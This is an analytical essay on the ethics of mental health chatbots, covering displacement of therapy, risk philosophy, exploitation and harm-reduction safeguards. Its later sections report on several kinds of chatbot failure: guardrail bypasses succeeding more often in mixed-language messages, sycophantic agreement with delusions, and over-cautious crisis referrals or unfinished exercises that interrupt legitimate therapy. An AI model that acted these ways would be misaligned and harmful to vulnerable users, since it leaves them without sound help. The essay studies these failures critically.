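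Shi and colleagues found a similar shift after a single conversation. In two further experiments, participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either a chatbot or another participant. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. This is weaker evidence about displacement, because few people's realistic alternative to a chatbot is a stranger on the internet, and a friend who knows their history would be much harder to replace.

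These results don't necessarily contradict the Mexican trial. A woman may become more willing to book a therapist and less inclined to call her brother, because she sees the therapist as treatment and the chatbot as company. The women in Mexico also felt less lonely with the app, by about 0.2 SD, so confiding in it didn't seem to leave them with less company overall. They were more distressed than a typical ChatGPT user, and their app was built around exercises as well as conversation.

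Replacing human help with a chatbot is most dangerous in a crisis, when a friend can come over and a crisis line can send help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI during a mental health crisis, found that they tended to prefer AI to human help at those times. The researchers regard asking a chatbot as a form of seeking help, and so a positive step. That seems right for someone who would otherwise have been alone, but much less reassuring for someone who would otherwise have called a person for help.

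### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

Whether displacement outweighs the good a chatbot does depends on how common it is and on how much better human care would have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot improves people's mental health by 0.3 SD compared with no help and human care improves it by 0.6 SD. A share *s* of users give up human care for the chatbot, and the rest would have had no help. Each person in the first group loses 0.3 SD and everyone else gains 0.3 SD, so the average gain is:

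0.3 × (1 − *s*) − 0.3 × *s* = 0.3 − 0.6*s*

If no users give up human care, the average gain is 0.3 SD. If 20% do, the gain falls to 0.18 SD, and if 50% do, it falls to zero. The share of users who must give up human care to cancel the gain equals the chatbot's benefit divided by the benefit of human care. If the benefit of human care were 0.9 SD, that share would be a third.

Scarcity limits how high *s* can be, because people can't give up care they couldn't have got. In a district where only one user in ten could find a therapist or counsellor, the average gain in this example can't fall below 0.24 SD. In a wealthy city where most users could find one, the same chatbot might do more harm than good. This is a good reason to take the scarcity argument seriously where care is scarce, and to doubt it when a company uses it to defend a product whose customers mostly have insurance.

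As a rough guide to scale, 145 of the 638 AI users (23%) in the survey by Ueda and colleagues went to a professional less often. Even if AI had caused all of them to give up care entirely, which is very unlikely, the average user in this example would still gain about 0.16 SD. But the survey misses people who would have tried therapy for the first time if they had not had AI. The assumed benefit of 0.3 SD also comes from purpose-built products. If ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot is worth only 0.1 SD, the break-even share is 17%, and the average user would be worse off if 23% gave up care. So whether the average user benefits depends at least as much on how well general-purpose chatbots work, which trials have barely tested, as on how many people leave therapy for them.

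The calculation can also include people whom the chatbot leads to human care, each of whom moves from a gain of 0.3 SD to one of 0.6 SD. If 5% of users do so, as in Mexico, the average gain rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 SD, or one-twentieth of the chatbot's own benefit. That matches the researchers' estimate that therapy explained at most 5% of the improvement. Leading some women to therapists therefore added little to the average benefit, though it may matter a great deal to the severely distressed women who went.

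### More patients for the same therapists

A chatbot that sends people to therapists only helps if the therapists have room for them. In England, some of the National Health Service's talking therapy services have tried this with Limbic Access, a chatbot on their websites that takes referrals but doesn't offer treatment. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, some of whose authors developed and sell the chatbot, it asks for the details a service needs to accept a patient, gives questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, and attaches the answers to the referral.

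Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, compared 14 services that introduced a self-referral chatbot with 14 that didn't. Self-referrals rose by 15% with the chatbot and by 6% with ordinary web forms, according to *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary on the study. Among people from ethnic minorities, who are less likely to receive psychological therapy in Britain, the rise with the chatbot was 29%. The study wasn't randomised, and services already trying to attract more patients may have been quicker to adopt the chatbot. The study still suggests that a chatbot designed to get people into treatment can do so, but it doesn't show whether one designed to keep people talking would have the same effect.

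Sin asks what happened to the extra patients, and warns that the chatbot may only move the bottleneck. If a service can treat 1,000 people a month and its monthly referrals rise from 1,000 to 1,150, it still treats 1,000, and the queue grows by 150 a month. People whom the old system missed may still get a fairer share of the places, and clinicians might save some time if patients have already answered the questionnaires. But the service would treat more people only if it used that time to see them, or hired more therapists.

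The same problem would arise if Mexico's government gave the app to everyone. If a million women responded as the women in the trial did, about 52,000 more would see a therapist in any given month. A thousand women scattered across the country can find appointments with little effect on other patients, but 52,000 might well take places from others. Angelucci and colleagues assume that therapy costs $100 a month, so the extra therapy would cost about $31 per woman over six months, five times the $6 cost of the app. The women themselves or the state would have to pay for it.

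### Budgets and political pressure

The fear that governments will cut human services because chatbots exist is reasonable, but there is very little evidence for or against it. Angelucci and colleagues don't expect harmful effects at scale, but they say their argument is conceptual. Their trial couldn't have detected such effects. A ministry was unlikely to change its budget because a thousand women had a new app, and any cuts would have harmed both groups in the trial equally, so comparing the groups wouldn't have revealed the harm.

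Governments would have a strong motive to move some money from therapists to apps, because a month of therapy for one patient would pay for a month of the app for a hundred people. Doing so might do more good on average, if the app gives each user half the benefit of human care. It would hurt people for whom the app is no substitute, such as those with psychosis or in a suicidal crisis, and they are rarely in a strong position to object. Lay counselling is a closer competitor to the app than conventional therapy is. At $66 a course, it still costs eleven times as much as six months of the app, but it provides a person who can follow up.

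The risk that chatbots will replace human care probably differs between countries. A typical low-income country spends so little on mental health that there is almost nothing to cut, but the ministry and its donors might buy an app instead of building services. Rich countries have more existing care to cut, and an insurer or a university can quietly leave a counsellor's post vacant and point to the app when people complain.

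Chatbots could either reduce or increase political pressure for more human care. People who feel somewhat better may complain less. But the women in Mexico looked for therapists, and people who look for one and can't find one have a new reason to complain. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers could compare regions that adopt a chatbot early with similar regions that adopt it later, and track counsellors' posts, waiting times and spending per person in both. If a government introduced the chatbot region by region in random order, the comparison would be nearly as good as a trial.

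## Whether being better than nothing is good enough

Suppose that a chatbot does leave most of its users better off than their realistic alternatives would. Four objections accept this and still dispute that its use is justified. They bear differently on a person using a chatbot, a company offering one, and a state licensing or funding one:

| Objection | Person using it | Company offering it | State licensing or funding it |
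|---|---|---|---|
| It causes some deaths | Weak, if she understands the risk and isn't especially vulnerable | Strong, unless the company looks for harm and protects vulnerable users | Strong, for the same reason |
| It simulates care | Weak, if nobody misleads her | Strong, if the product implies duties that nobody has accepted | Strongest, because patients trust a health service |
| It takes advantage of unjust scarcity | Hardly applies | Strong, if the terms are unfair | Strongest, because the state helps to cause the scarcity |
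| The provider could do better | Hardly applies | Strong, where improvements are cheap | Strong, within the state's means |

### A few deaths against many people helped

The objection about deaths runs as follows:

1. Causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it.
2. A chatbot with millions of users will probably cause some deaths.
3. A company that offers no chatbot only fails to help people.
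4. Modest relief for many people doesn't justify causing a few deaths.

Therefore the company shouldn't offer the chatbot, even if its total benefit is large.

Philosophers disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. In James Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones plans to drown his own cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people see little moral difference, and Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Warren Quinn thought such cases miss the point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. In his view, people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped, so harming them takes more justification, although an unjustified failure to help can be just as bad. Even on this view, a good enough reason can justify causing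 harm.

It isn't always obvious whether a developer has caused harm or failed to prevent it. If a chatbot misses a hint that someone is suicidal, its developer has arguably failed to prevent a death. If the chatbot encourages her plan, the developer has helped to cause her death, even if she would have found the same encouragement on an internet forum. The encyclopedia gives the example of an SS officer who tortures someone to death. He killed the victim even though a colleague would have done it in his absence. Comparing a chatbot with the realistic alternative can therefore show that it didn't raise the number of deaths, but not that its developer caused none.

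It is harder to say whether many small benefits can outweigh a death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving one woman from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's gains and losses, would prevent the headaches if there were enough of them. Contractualists think an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and they would always save the woman. A two-point improvement on the PHQ-9 matters more than avoiding a headache but much less than a life, so a contractualist might object to a chatbot that caused a death, however many people it helped by that amount.

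One reply is that a small risk can be in everybody's interest. Rüger recounts an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, compared with 8 for the safe one. About 1,000 children will die, but the risky vaccine gave each of them better prospects beforehand, and Frick thinks we could justify it to each on that ground. Ana could likewise accept a one-in-a-million risk that a chatbot will lead to her death in return for a good chance of feeling better. People accept a similar risk when they take a long drive.

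But this reply works only if the risk is spread fairly evenly. Frick rejects a vaccine that would certainly save 999,000 children and fail 1,000 whom doctors have already identified by their genes, because it was never a good bet for those 1,000. Chatbots may resemble this vaccine more than the lottery, since the worst harm probably falls mostly on people with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A company can't honestly tell the man who suspects his neighbours that the gamble was in his interest if it knew that its chatbot tends to agree with such suspicions.

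Rüger thinks it makes no moral difference if the company doesn't know which users are vulnerable. He changes the example so that the same genes doom 1,000 children but the doctors have lost the test results, and argues that we should judge the vaccine as before. Frick is more lenient, and would allow such a vaccine if identifying the doomed children were very expensive. Even on Frick's view, a company that could cheaply detect signs of psychosis has no excuse for not trying.

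Medicine has long accepted treatments that occasionally kill people. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Some vaccinated infants then developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction that is occasionally fatal. At first nobody knew whether the vaccine was responsible, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* from the CDC, the US public health agency. The CDC quickly recommended suspending the vaccine and opened two emergency investigations, which found that it caused about one case of intussusception for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999.

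*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* points out that the withdrawal also affected countries where the balance of risks and benefits was very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccinating a million infants causes 20 deaths from bowel obstruction. The vaccine might prevent 10 deaths in a rich country, where hospitals can treat severe diarrhoea, and 1,000 in a poor one. It would then be worth using only in the poor country. This supports the best-available standard, because the acceptable risk of a treatment depends on what happens to people without it.

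Safety rules can also lead to deaths. In 2009 WHO recommended that infants start rotavirus vaccination by 15 weeks of age and finish before 32 weeks, to limit the risk of bowel obstruction. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (2012) warns that these limits could reduce coverage in developing countries, where infants often get their vaccines late. Similarly, a chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide might protect its developer but leave the user with nobody to talk to.

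However, patients or their parents agree to a known risk before a vaccination, and health agencies look for harm afterwards. Dutta Roy (2026), in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, argues that chatbots lack any real moment of consent, because a 14-year-old who clicks through the terms of service consents in form only. Adults can't give fully informed consent either while nobody knows how large the risk is. Dutta Roy, who works on AI for a large American health provider, wants companies to monitor harm after release, as drug makers do, and an independent council to have the power to delay launches.

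He also argues that benefits to many users can't justify the worst outcomes for a few who had no say in the design. He draws partly on John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they make the worst-off people better off. But it isn't clear who is worst off, since it might be a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to die or one who dies because she had nothing to talk to. Applied strictly, the principle would also rule out a vaccine that saves 1,000 infants and kills 20. The principle is much more persuasive against a company that has made no effort to find out which users it harms.

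People who suffer rare harm may also have a claim to compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Each person under the flight paths has a lifetime risk of one in a million, but ten million people live there, so we should expect about ten such injuries. The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks air travel is permissible if airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Endörfer agrees about compensation, but argues that a theory based only on the risk beforehand can't explain why Jeb should be compensated in full, since a one-in-a-million risk of losing an arm worth $1 million is worth only $1.

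If a delusional user attacked someone, the victim would be in much the same position as Jeb, because he got no benefit from the chatbot. Ana can accept a risk for herself, but not for him. A company that imposes risks on both should be prepared to pay for the rare disasters as well as try to prevent them.

### Sympathy from a program

Limbic's website offers this example of its chatbot's replies: "I understand, James. Anxiety can be incredibly challenging." Gauntlett-Gilbert, in *Mental Health Chatbots*, argues that such text fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is language meant to produce an effect regardless of whether it is true. Gauntlett-Gilbert, a consultant psychologist, accepts that anxiety is challenging, but denies that anything in the system understands James. His case suggests a broader objection:

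1. Phrases such as "I'm here for you" imply that someone cares about the user and has accepted duties towards her.
2. In an unsupervised conversation, nobody has.
3. It is wrong to comfort a vulnerable person by giving her a false impression, even if she feels better and never finds out.

A chatbot's developer can therefore wrong a user who is entirely satisfied with it. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots* describes an "ethical gap" between the therapeutic relationship that such programs simulate and the duties they can't fulfil. The concern is common among ethicists. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviews 101 articles, 24 of which discuss deception or the tendency to treat machines as people.

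The obvious answer is that users know they are talking to a machine. A reader can take comfort from a self-help book that says "you are not alone" without believing the author is thinking of her. Many users also know the drawbacks. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of whom kept a diary for four weeks. Participants worried about dependence, privacy and chatbots that just agreed with them, and many kept using them anyway. One participant, who had no one to talk things over with, said "I actually do wish I had somebody".

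A person can know that they're talking to a machine and still come to rely on it as they would on another person, so a single notice on the first screen doesn't fully answer the objection. Most of the participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One realised this only when a conversation upset her.

A chatbot's claim to understand is different from its implied promise of help. It is hard to know whether a language model understands anything, but Ana may lose little by getting that wrong. She could lose a great deal by being wrong about whether anyone will notice if she stops replying, which is an easy question to answer. A developer could keep the sympathetic tone and remove the false promise by having the chatbot write, for example, "You can write here at any hour, but no person reads these messages." Gauntlett-Gilbert suggests a stricter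 version, that "this model will reliably generate empathic-sounding text" on request, which is accurate but unlikely to comfort anyone.

Honesty may not make a chatbot much less helpful. In the Swedish trial, misleading people about who wrote their feedback made no detectable difference, which weakly suggests that a chatbot needn't pretend to care in order to help.

This objection counts most against states and health services. Gauntlett-Gilbert points out that ChatGPT was never presented as a product for vulnerable patients, whereas Britain's National Health Service uses Limbic's product. The British regulator requires psychologists to be honest, even when patients like an untruth. He argues that professionals who recommend a chatbot remain responsible for what it tells people. In *A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents*, Herbener, Klincewicz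 and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that replacing practitioners could weaken patients' rights and their trust in health care. They discuss an arrangement in which a practitioner stays involved and the patient uses the chatbot between sessions.

Ana has no practitioner to lose, so the objection is much weaker at home. She might share Weizenbaum's view that simulated sympathy is degrading even when it is honestly labelled. That would be a good reason for her not to use a language model, but not to stop a neighbour who finds it helpful.

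### Taking advantage of people with no alternative

If wealthy people see therapists while poor people get software, a country has two-tier care. The objection to chatbots as the lower tier goes like this:

1. Many people lack mental health care because their societies have treated them unjustly.
2. A company that profits from their lack of alternatives takes unfair advantage of them.
3. Cheap chatbots make the injustice easier to tolerate, and so help it to last.

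Therefore offering them may be wrong even if every user gains.

Defenders can respond with what the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the non-worseness claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) states it, a deal can't be worse than no deal when both sides benefit and consent, nobody else suffers, and the stronger side had a right not to deal at all. Berkey's *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?* explains how this claim leads to permission. Applied to chatbots, the argument is that a company may offer Ana nothing, and offering her a chatbot that helps is no worse than that. Whatever is no worse than a permissible option is itself permissible, so the company may offer the chatbot on any terms she accepts. It does seem odd to condemn a company that helps her a little but not the thousands that don't help her at all.

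The conditions are hard to meet, however. Other people could suffer if clinics and ministries cut human services, and it is uncertain whether users' consent is valid. Vecchione and colleagues describe "a structurally unfair tradeoff", in which people accept risks because they lack other support, while the products are designed to keep them engaged. Their study had only 18 participants, so it can't show how common this is. Having only one option doesn't by itself make consent worthless, since a patient can consent to an operation when only one surgeon is available. It is a more serious problem if users don't know that the company profits from longer conversations, or what it does with those conversations.

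The requirement that the provider be free to provide nothing matters most for governments. Berkey imagines a man with one dose of a drug that cost him $10. A woman will die without it, and he demands 90% of her income for the rest of her life. She gains from the deal, but he already had a duty to sell her the drug at a reasonable price, so he can't defend himself by saying that she would be worse off with nothing. If a government owes its citizens basic mental health care, it can't defend a low-quality chatbot by saying that it is better than nothing.

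In a variation, ten people need the dose and only one gets it, on the same harsh terms. Berkey argues that the nine who die have at least as strong a complaint as the exploited woman. People with no internet connection would be in a similar position if a government met its duty by handing out an app, because they would get neither the app nor the care they were owed.

Faraci (2019) notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, and that Wertheimer himself rejected it. Faraci's example is an employer who hires a man for less than he needs to live on, although she could pay him more and still make a profit. She had no duty to hire him, but Faraci argues that once they produce something together, fairness limits how much of the gain she may keep. The worker's agreement doesn't cancel her obligation, just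 as someone who owes you $100 still owes you $50 if you accept half because you can't get the rest.

The same could be true of a chatbot. Suppose a version that encourages Ana to log off and call a friend would improve her PHQ-9 score by three points. The company instead releases one that keeps her talking, which improves her score by two points and earns more money. She is better off than she would be with nothing, but the company has made more money by helping her less than it could have. She may be right to use the chatbot even though the company was wrong to offer it in that form.

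*Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, an article about clinical research in poor countries, argues that a voluntary deal that benefits both sides can be worse than neglect if it takes advantage of unjust conditions, because the stronger party becomes complicit in the injustice. This seems right about a company that sells an app while lobbying against public funding for counsellors. But the argument can't apply to everyone who responds to unjust scarcity, because a charity that offered a free and honest chatbot would then be complicit too.

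Even if an offer is wrong, banning it may be worse. Faraci thinks outsiders should leave the employer alone if their interference would only put the worker out of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two better responses. A government can give vulnerable people resources so they don't have to accept bad terms. It can also forbid the bad terms, which works when the company would rather offer better ones than leave the market. A large developer would probably accept a rule against designs that prolong conversations, but it might well withdraw a free chatbot if it had to employ a clinician to read every message.

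The worry that chatbots will entrench the scarcity of care is largely a prediction about politics. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found authors who fear that constant availability could become an excuse for removing existing services, but there is hardly any evidence yet about whether it will. Refusing people a chatbot doesn't give them a therapist. Withholding help so that people keep demanding better care would use their distress as a political tool, which is hard to justify to someone who is depressed now. Ana does nothing unjust by typing a message tonight, since she is one of the people the injustice harms, but a minister who buys the app and then cuts counsellors' posts makes that injustice worse.

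### Local standards of care and the HIV trials

In 1994, researchers found that the drug AZT could cut transmission of HIV from mothers to babies by about two-thirds. Women took it during pregnancy and labour, and their babies took it for six weeks after birth. The drug alone cost about $800 per patient. According to the New York Review of Books, the countries that most needed it were spending less than $25 per person on health care each year.

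Researchers therefore tested a shorter course that cost about $50. The trials involved some 17,000 pregnant women, mostly in southern Africa and Thailand, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*. The women generally got either the short course or a placebo. In the United States, the control group would have received the full course. Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* pointed out that both US-funded studies in the United States gave every woman effective drugs, while only one of 16 studies in developing countries did.

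Defenders argued that the trial left the women on placebo no worse off, since they would have had no treatment anyway, and that the others gained. According to The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism*, Peter Lurie, a physician at the American consumer group Public Citizen, conceded that "those two statements are true". But he denied that they justified the trials, and wanted researchers to compare the short course with something close to the proven one. Otherwise, Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* warned, bad health care in poor countries could justify studies that "could never pass ethical muster in the sponsoring country". In the journal editorial *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, Angell drew a parallel with the notorious American study that left poor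 men's syphilis untreated, whose defenders had also pointed out that such men rarely got treatment.

The critics' reasoning can be adapted to chatbots:

1. People who take on the job of helping others owe them the help they can reasonably give.
2. The fact that those others would otherwise get nothing doesn't reduce what they are owed.
3. Some providers of chatbots could reasonably give much more than a marginal improvement.

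Therefore a provider hasn't done enough just by beating the alternative.

The trial results support part of the defenders' case. *clinical trials developing countries scientific and ethical issues* reports that the short course cut transmission by 51% in Thailand, and that the sponsors then stopped using placebos there and in Côte d'Ivoire. Suppose a ministry has $80,000, and a quarter of babies would be infected without treatment. It could give 100 women the full course and prevent about 17 infections, or give 1,600 women the short course and prevent about 204. If it insisted on the best treatment for each patient, about 187 more babies would be infected.

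But this is an argument for supplying the short course, and the dispute was about how to test it. Bayer, a public health scholar, recounts that WHO favoured placebo trials when cheaper treatments were urgently needed. The critics thought researchers could learn enough without leaving thousands of women untreated. London's *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* traces the disagreement to two readings of equipoise, the principle that a trial is ethical only if experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. Roughly, the narrower reading lets researchers disregard a proven treatment that local clinics don't provide. London prefers the broader reading because it does more to stop researchers exploiting "the brute fact of social deprivation".

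Public Eye's *International ethical standards* calls the World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki the reference text in this field. The current version generally requires researchers to test new treatments against the best proven one. It permits a placebo or no treatment if there are compelling scientific reasons and patients run no extra risk of serious or irreversible harm. Under that rule, researchers could probably put people with mild depression on a waiting list for a few weeks, but not people in a suicidal crisis. People still disagree about whether "best proven" means the best treatment anywhere or the best that a country could realistically supply.

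A company that sells a chatbot isn't running a placebo trial, and it usually isn't withholding a proven treatment from its users. But it may have a safer version of its own product. Suppose a developer has an older model that often mishandles talk of psychosis and a newer one that handles it well but costs slightly more to run. If it gives the newer model to subscribers and leaves everyone else with the older one, it can't excuse itself by saying that the older one is better than nothing, because the extra cost is small and the harm could be irreversible. Having clinicians read every message is more like the $800 course, because it would make each conversation safer, but a company that had to pay for it might serve far fewer people.

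What a state can reasonably provide depends on its budget, which it sets itself. A ministry in a low-income country might sensibly pay for both an app and some lay counselling, and reserve the counsellors for people who are too ill for an app or have no phone. But on a budget of four cents a head, both programmes would be inadequate, and the country's citizens could fairly ask why the budget is so small.

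## Reducing harm: design, clinical practice and law

Millions of people will go on confiding in chatbots whatever ethicists and regulators conclude about them. Harm reduction means making a risky practice safer for people who will do it anyway, instead of only trying to stop it. The idea comes from drug policy. In the 1980s, people who injected drugs were infecting one another with HIV and hepatitis through shared needles, and health workers in Amsterdam and other cities began handing out clean ones without endorsing heroin use. In 1988 a British government advisory council judged that the spread of HIV was a greater danger than drug misuse itself.

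The scarcity argument has four premises, and people dispute most of them. The case for harm reduction depends only on the premise that people will use chatbots anyway, so someone who finds simulated sympathy degrading can still want chatbots to respond properly when users talk about suicide. Harm reduction also covers people for whom a chatbot fails the best-available standard. A man who is suspicious of his neighbours would be better off without a chatbot that agrees with him, but he may use one anyway, so its replies still matter a great deal.

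The comparison with needle exchanges is imperfect because a chatbot company may earn more when people talk for longer, while a needle exchange earns nothing when people inject more. Safer chatbots might also look more respectable and attract people who could see a therapist. That is a reason to label them honestly and check who is using them, while still making them safer.

### How safeguards work and how they fail

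Mindsurf, the app in the Mexican trial, has four safeguards, which Angelucci and colleagues describe in an appendix. The company limits what the AI agent will discuss, looks for signs of acute distress, has people review conversations, and regularly tests the agent with harmful or unusual messages.

The limit on topics reduces the chance that the agent will invent facts about something its sources don't cover. When someone asked for a recipe, it said it couldn't provide one and described the principles of healthy eating instead. But people's problems can extend beyond the permitted topics. If a woman can't sleep because of a debt and the agent won't discuss debt, she may take the whole problem to a chatbot that will.

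If the software detects that a user may harm herself, it acknowledges her distress and encourages her to contact an emergency number, a helpline or a relative she named when she registered. Naming a relative is a sensible precaution where crisis lines are poor, because the relative may answer when the helpline doesn't. But the software relies on what she writes and can easily miss hints. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot that answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing users to emergency care.

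Crisis detection may also be worse where care is scarcest. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a study in which deliberate attempts to bypass models' safety guardrails succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the messages mixed languages. People in distress aren't trying to bypass guardrails, so these figures don't measure missed crises. But many people in India and Kenya mix languages every day, and a developer who has tested only in English doesn't know how well its safeguards work for them.

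Mindsurf's reviewers read flagged conversations to find false alarms, and samples of the rest to find cases the software missed. Sampling can reveal common faults but is a poor way to find individual people in crisis. If 100,000 unflagged conversations include ten missed crises and reviewers sample 1% of the conversations, they have about a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten. Reviewers may also read a conversation days after it ended. In the Therabot trial, clinicians supervised every reply and had to step in 13 times, for instance after the chatbot gave inappropriate medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues think such close supervision is unlikely to work at scale, and suggest using software to pick out the riskiest conversations for people to read.

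Tests before release can't anticipate everything users will write. Woebot's developers tested a generative version of their chatbot on up to 42 invented users and found no violations of their rules. In the trial that followed, they recorded four undesirable replies to real users, one of which endorsed being hungover after drinking. Nobody came to serious harm.

When a chatbot does detect a crisis, it usually gives the user a phone number. Clare R, another chatbot in the review, also blocks further use of the app. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) mentions a company that built a model for therapy but tells users in crisis that they aren't allowed to use it. These policies prevent the chatbot from writing something harmful during a crisis. They also leave the user alone unless she makes the call, and her local line may already have failed to help her. A better handover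 would keep the conversation open while she calls, ask whether she has tried the line before, and suggest someone else to contact if she has.

Sycophancy is harder to fix because it affects the model's responses in general. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026, no single setting turns it off. Companies have to adjust several things, including the model's standing instructions and the signals that reward it in training. Users can also change their own settings, but someone who is becoming delusional is unlikely to ask a chatbot to disagree more. If developers overcorrect and the chatbot disputes everything, the people who most need an occasional challenge will soon stop using it.

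Each method of checking age has its own weakness. A 14-year-old can invent a date of birth. An identity document is harder to fake, but many adults will refuse to show one to a service they use because it feels private. Software can estimate age from how someone writes, but it will sometimes mistake adults for children and children for adults. What happens after the check matters as much as its accuracy. If a company shuts out a 15-year-old, she may move to a companion app that doesn't check age. Offering her a stricter version for teenagers would at least keep her with a company that has considered her age.

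Limits on session length have some indirect support. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a test of 27 models in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over several turns of adversarial conversation. In Mexico, women who kept full access to the app for longer did no better than women who lost most of their access after three months, so users may lose little from moderate limits. A hard cut-off could come in the middle of a crisis, however. Reminders to take a break are gentler, but people often ignore frequent alerts, as a speaker pointed out at a federal advisory meeting on these products.

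Researchers rarely check whether these safeguards work. Only two of the 21 studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review reported formally monitoring for adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. A larger review, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, found that 18% of studies of chatbots for clients had a protocol for detecting acute risk and 16% screened for harmful replies. These figures show only how often studies included safeguards, which may not have worked. A more encouraging test in the same paper used simulated vulnerable users. About a third of their conversations with popular character-based chatbots left them with worse symptoms, and adding a separate safety program significantly reduced that rate.

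### When safety training gets in the way of therapy

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (April 2026) raises the opposite worry, that training models to be cautious can make them bad at treatment. Its main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient describes the traumatic memory in detail while the therapist helps her stay with it, so that she learns she can bear the distress. A therapist who comforts her too early may teach her to keep avoiding the memory.

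Researchers gave four models 250 moments from artificial therapy sessions. In one, a client is reliving a car crash in which she froze in front of oncoming traffic. The reference reply only asks her to rate her distress. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead drew her attention to the floor beneath her feet, assured her that she was safe, and mentioned emergency services and a crisis line. In another session, it mistook a memory of a hostage situation for an emergency in progress and told the client to follow the authorities' instructions.

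Three other AI models judged the replies. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely a reply resembled what a therapist following the treatment would provide.

| Model | Routine moments | Moments of imminent risk | Misplaced crisis referrals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.33 | 139 |
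| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 50 |

All four did worse when the risk was highest, but only six of the 250 moments were in that category, and elsewhere the paper gives Sonnet's score for those six as 0.33. The judges also disagreed widely, with one giving the replies an average of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness and another 0.90. No clinicians checked the scores.

The experiment can't support the title's claim that safety training caused the bad replies, because the researchers didn't test the same models without that training. Sonnet, which has also had safety training, almost never gave a misplaced crisis referral. The other models may have been poor at recognising a therapy exercise, and better training might fix that without making them less careful.

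A second experiment used 146 written CBT exercises that involve questioning unhelpful thoughts. The researchers added a line to 29 exercises, such as one about thoughts of self-harm. At least one judge flagged a safety message in 31% of Sonnet's replies to these, compared with 0.7% for the original exercises. Sonnet typically completed the exercise and then checked on the client. The paper counts this as interference, which is debatable, because many therapists would also want to ask about self-harm before moving on. Qwen and Gemini scored almost perfectly by carrying on as before. GPT-OSS-20B had the clearest problem, leaving nearly 30% of the altered exercises unfinished.

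The finding about exposure matters most for a company that sells a chatbot as a trauma treatment, and less for a woman who starts describing an assault to ChatGPT at home. She has no therapist with her and hasn't agreed to an exposure exercise, so helping her calm down may well be right. A developer can't choose one response for both situations, and the model often has too little information to tell them apart.

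### Missed crises and needless interruptions

Any system that looks for crises will miss some and raise false alarms about others. Making it more sensitive reduces one error and increases the other. Here are two possible settings for the same detector, with invented numbers for 10,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a real crisis:

| Setting | Crises detected | Crises missed | Other conversations interrupted |
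|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 500 |
| Relaxed | 80 | 20 | 50 |

The sensitive setting detects 15 more crises and interrupts 450 more people who aren't in one. It is worth using if the benefit of detecting one crisis is more than 30 times the harm of one needless interruption.

If the chatbot asks whether the user is safe and then continues the conversation, the sensitive setting is probably the better choice. That is less clear if it ends the conversation, because some of the 450 will learn never to mention their darkest thoughts and others will move to a chatbot that doesn't interrupt. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years and only wants to talk about a bad day may get the same phone number every time. The 95 people in real danger lose the conversation too. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that guidance from WHO and the British government favours responses that vary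 with the level of risk, which lets a developer use a sensitive detector without ending the conversation with everyone it flags.

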